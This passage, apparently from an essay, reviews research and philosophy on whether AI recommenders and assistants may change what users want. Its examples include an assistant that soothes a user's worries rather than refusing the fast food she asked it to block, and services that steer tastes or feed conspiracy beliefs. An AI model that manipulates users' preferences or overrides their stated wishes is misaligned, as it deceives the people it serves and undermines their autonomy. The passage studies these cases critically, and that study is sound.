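| Myopic reward | Those of the present step only | Can still influence her, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has judged to be correct | Somebody has to make that judgement |
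| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | May permit only inaction |

Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks come closest to the real-time rule. The final-reward rule, which judges the outcome by the preferences a person ends up with, is even more permissive. Suppose Alice, worried about her health, asks an assistant to refuse her later requests for fast food. The assistant instead soothes her worries, and she ends up eating unhealthily without guilt. By her final preferences, the assistant has served her well, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

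Going by the initial preferences seems safer because a system then can't gain by replacing them with others that are easier to satisfy, but this rule can still reward changing them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that judges everything by his initial ambition will encourage him to write poetry and keep him at it, even though this makes him stop wanting to be a poet.

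ParetoUD is the most cautious attempt to respect every version of a person. UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", which means that having the system must be at least as good as not having it under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the ways of acting that meet this condition, the system picks one that can't be improved under one reward function without becoming worse under another.

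Suppose that without the service Nina would hear ten pop songs on the radio. As a pop fan, she values a pop song at 1 and a jazz song at 0.2. If she became a jazz fan, those values would be reversed. Replacing one pop song with a jazz song would therefore lose her 0.8 by her pop-fan values and gain her 0.8 by her jazz-fan values. The rule forbids the replacement because it lets the service play her something new only if she loses nothing as a pop fan. If Paul's local station plays only jazz, the same rule forbids the service from replacing any of it with pop. The rule protects both listeners from the recommender by preserving whatever their radio stations happened to be playing.

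In the examples, each of the eight rules either permits influence that seems undesirable or is too cautious to be practical. The examples are deliberately simple and assume that the system knows everyone's preferences. One counterexample is enough to show that a rule can fail, but it doesn't show how often a working music service would meet such a case. Carroll and his co-authors are cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of which self to serve.

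### Asking people how they want to change

The eight rules omit what people think about the change itself. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, by Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin, criticises the use of random recommendations as a baseline for the same omission. Some users welcome the change a recommender causes, and a measure that penalises every unnatural shift would deprive them of it.

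A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have. Someone may enjoy a film but wish she didn't (a guilty pleasure), or dislike exercise but wish she liked it. People also care how their preferences change. They generally approve of changes that come from learning and practice, and disapprove when someone else alters their tastes without permission.

Meta-preferences can distinguish Nina from Paul without ranking their music. If Nina had long wished she could enjoy her father's jazz records, the service helped her become the listener she wanted to be. If Paul was proud of his jazz collection and would have hated the thought of giving it up, the service changed his taste in a way he didn't want. Their positions could be reversed. Paul may have been tired of being a snob who couldn't enjoy the songs his daughter sang in the car.

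Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how an item will change a user and ask for her consent before showing it, much as film classification warns viewers about a film's content. This is difficult when the change is gradual. A listener might agree a hundred times to a song slightly jazzier than the last, even though she would have refused if the service had asked at the start whether she wanted to stop caring about pop. To ask about the final result instead, the service would have to predict it a year ahead, and a company that could do that would also be very good at manipulating people.

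Past influences shape meta-preferences too. Nina may want to like jazz because she has learned that cultivated people do, and Marcuse would ask whose interest that serves. Ashton and Franklin believe that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but they admit that a recommender could try to change meta-preferences and then be described as having respected them. They leave open how easy this would be.

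Some models avoid the issue by assuming which part of a person is right. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) describes a listener who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Her rational side decides whether to start listening, and her impulsive side decides for how long. Suppose she listens to ten songs in a row when offered the singer and four when offered calm music. A service designed to maximize listening will keep offering the singer unless she turns him down more than 60% of the time.

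A user who refuses recommended content gives up some enjoyment now and gets better recommendations only later, so refusing is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. Shirali proves that users who plan beyond a critical horizon can steer the algorithm, while the others end up serving its objective. A small button for signalling disinterest makes steering much easier.

The model assumes that the listener's true interest is what her rational side wants, and that this stays fixed throughout a session. That is plausible for an afternoon at work, though Shirali notes that in the evening the same person may really want the singer. The model doesn't help with changes that take a year, because by then Nina's considered opinion of jazz has changed along with her habits.

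### A limit on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that technology inevitably shapes what people want, and that the task is to govern how it does so. They propose five constraints on any system that tries to make people better off:

- Inner coherence: the system should not cause lasting conflict between someone's passing wants and her goals, identity and values.
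- Reflective endorsement: at the end of the period, she should not regret how things went.
- Bounded influence: her preferences should not move too far from where they would have been under some baseline.
- Epistemic integrity: the system should not increase factual errors that affect what she wants.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

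Nina and Paul would both meet the standard of reflective endorsement, since both are happy with their new music. Bob would also meet it once he believed in conspiracy theories. Epistemic integrity gives better grounds for objecting to Bob's case, provided the theories are false, but it gives no grounds for objecting to a taste for pop, which is not a factual error.

Bounded influence is meant to catch changes that the person herself no longer minds. At each step, Kanwal and Tran measure the distance between a person's expected preferences under the actual system and under the baseline. They limit both this distance and its sum over time. The limit on each step restricts how far her expected preferences are from the baseline at that moment, however slowly they got there, although Kanwal and Tran present it as a limit on speed.

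Over a long enough period, the limit on the sum would rule out almost any lasting change, including one the user had asked for. Suppose that Nina moves ten points towards jazz in the first month and stays there, while her baseline doesn't move. She adds ten to the total every month, so she reaches a limit of 100 after ten months, although her preferences haven't changed since the first. The designers could avoid this by counting only new movement away from the baseline.

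They would still have to choose the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and comparison with a human tutor in education. They acknowledge that leaving people alone is a poor standard when their current path involves addiction, discrimination or violence, and that these choices depend on values as well as facts. For a music service, the baseline might be a random selection, a knowledgeable friend or a public radio station. If it were a friend who loves jazz, Nina's year would look ordinary and Paul's would look strange.

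### The free individual and the ideal user

Marcuse, like Carroll and colleagues, appeals to an imaginary person. His free individual is no longer indoctrinated and can say for herself what she needs. Carroll and colleagues' ideal user has access to everything and can take it all in, without a recommender deciding what she sees. In both cases her own preferences would be the standard, so nobody else has to say what she ought to like.

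The two people are free from different things. The ideal user may still come home exhausted from a job she hates and choose pop because it takes no effort to listen to. This choice meets Carroll and colleagues' standard but not Marcuse's, because he thinks the job and the need to recover from it are part of what keeps her unfree. A perfect catalogue would not satisfy him, since he holds that a wide choice of goods doesn't make people free if the goods help sustain a life of toil and fear.

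Neither ideal settles what Nina should listen to. The ability to process all music is not neutral, because processing jazz takes the kind of practice that her feed has given her. A pop fan could fairly object that the ideal user is just a trained jazz listener. The order of listening may also matter. Nina might find jazz shapeless if she heard all the pop first, or find pop thin if she started with jazz. If so, there are many possible well-informed versions of Nina with different preferences.

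It is even harder to find out what Nina would want if she were free. She might keep her jazz, go back to pop or lose interest in background music altogether. Asking her now can't settle it, because Marcuse doesn't accept her answer as her own until she is free, and he would say the same of Paul. In practice a critic has to answer on their behalf, which Marcuse said no tribunal may do.

Researchers can test random recommendations as a baseline and publish the results, and others can then dispute the choice of catalogue. Marcuse's standard is broader because critics can use it to question the catalogue itself, and the working day as well. But he offers no way to find out that he is wrong about a particular need without first changing society.

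A more modest test would use the actual Nina and Paul. The service could tell them how their feeds had changed and what it gained from the change, make their old music as easy to find as the new for a few months, and then ask each of them which taste they would rather have. They would not be perfectly free or fully informed, and resentment at having been steered might affect their answers. But if Nina kept her new taste for jazz and Paul wanted his old one back, there would be a reason to object to what the service did to Paul that does not depend on the merits of pop. The same objection would apply to Nina if she wanted her old taste back, even if her friends admired her new one.
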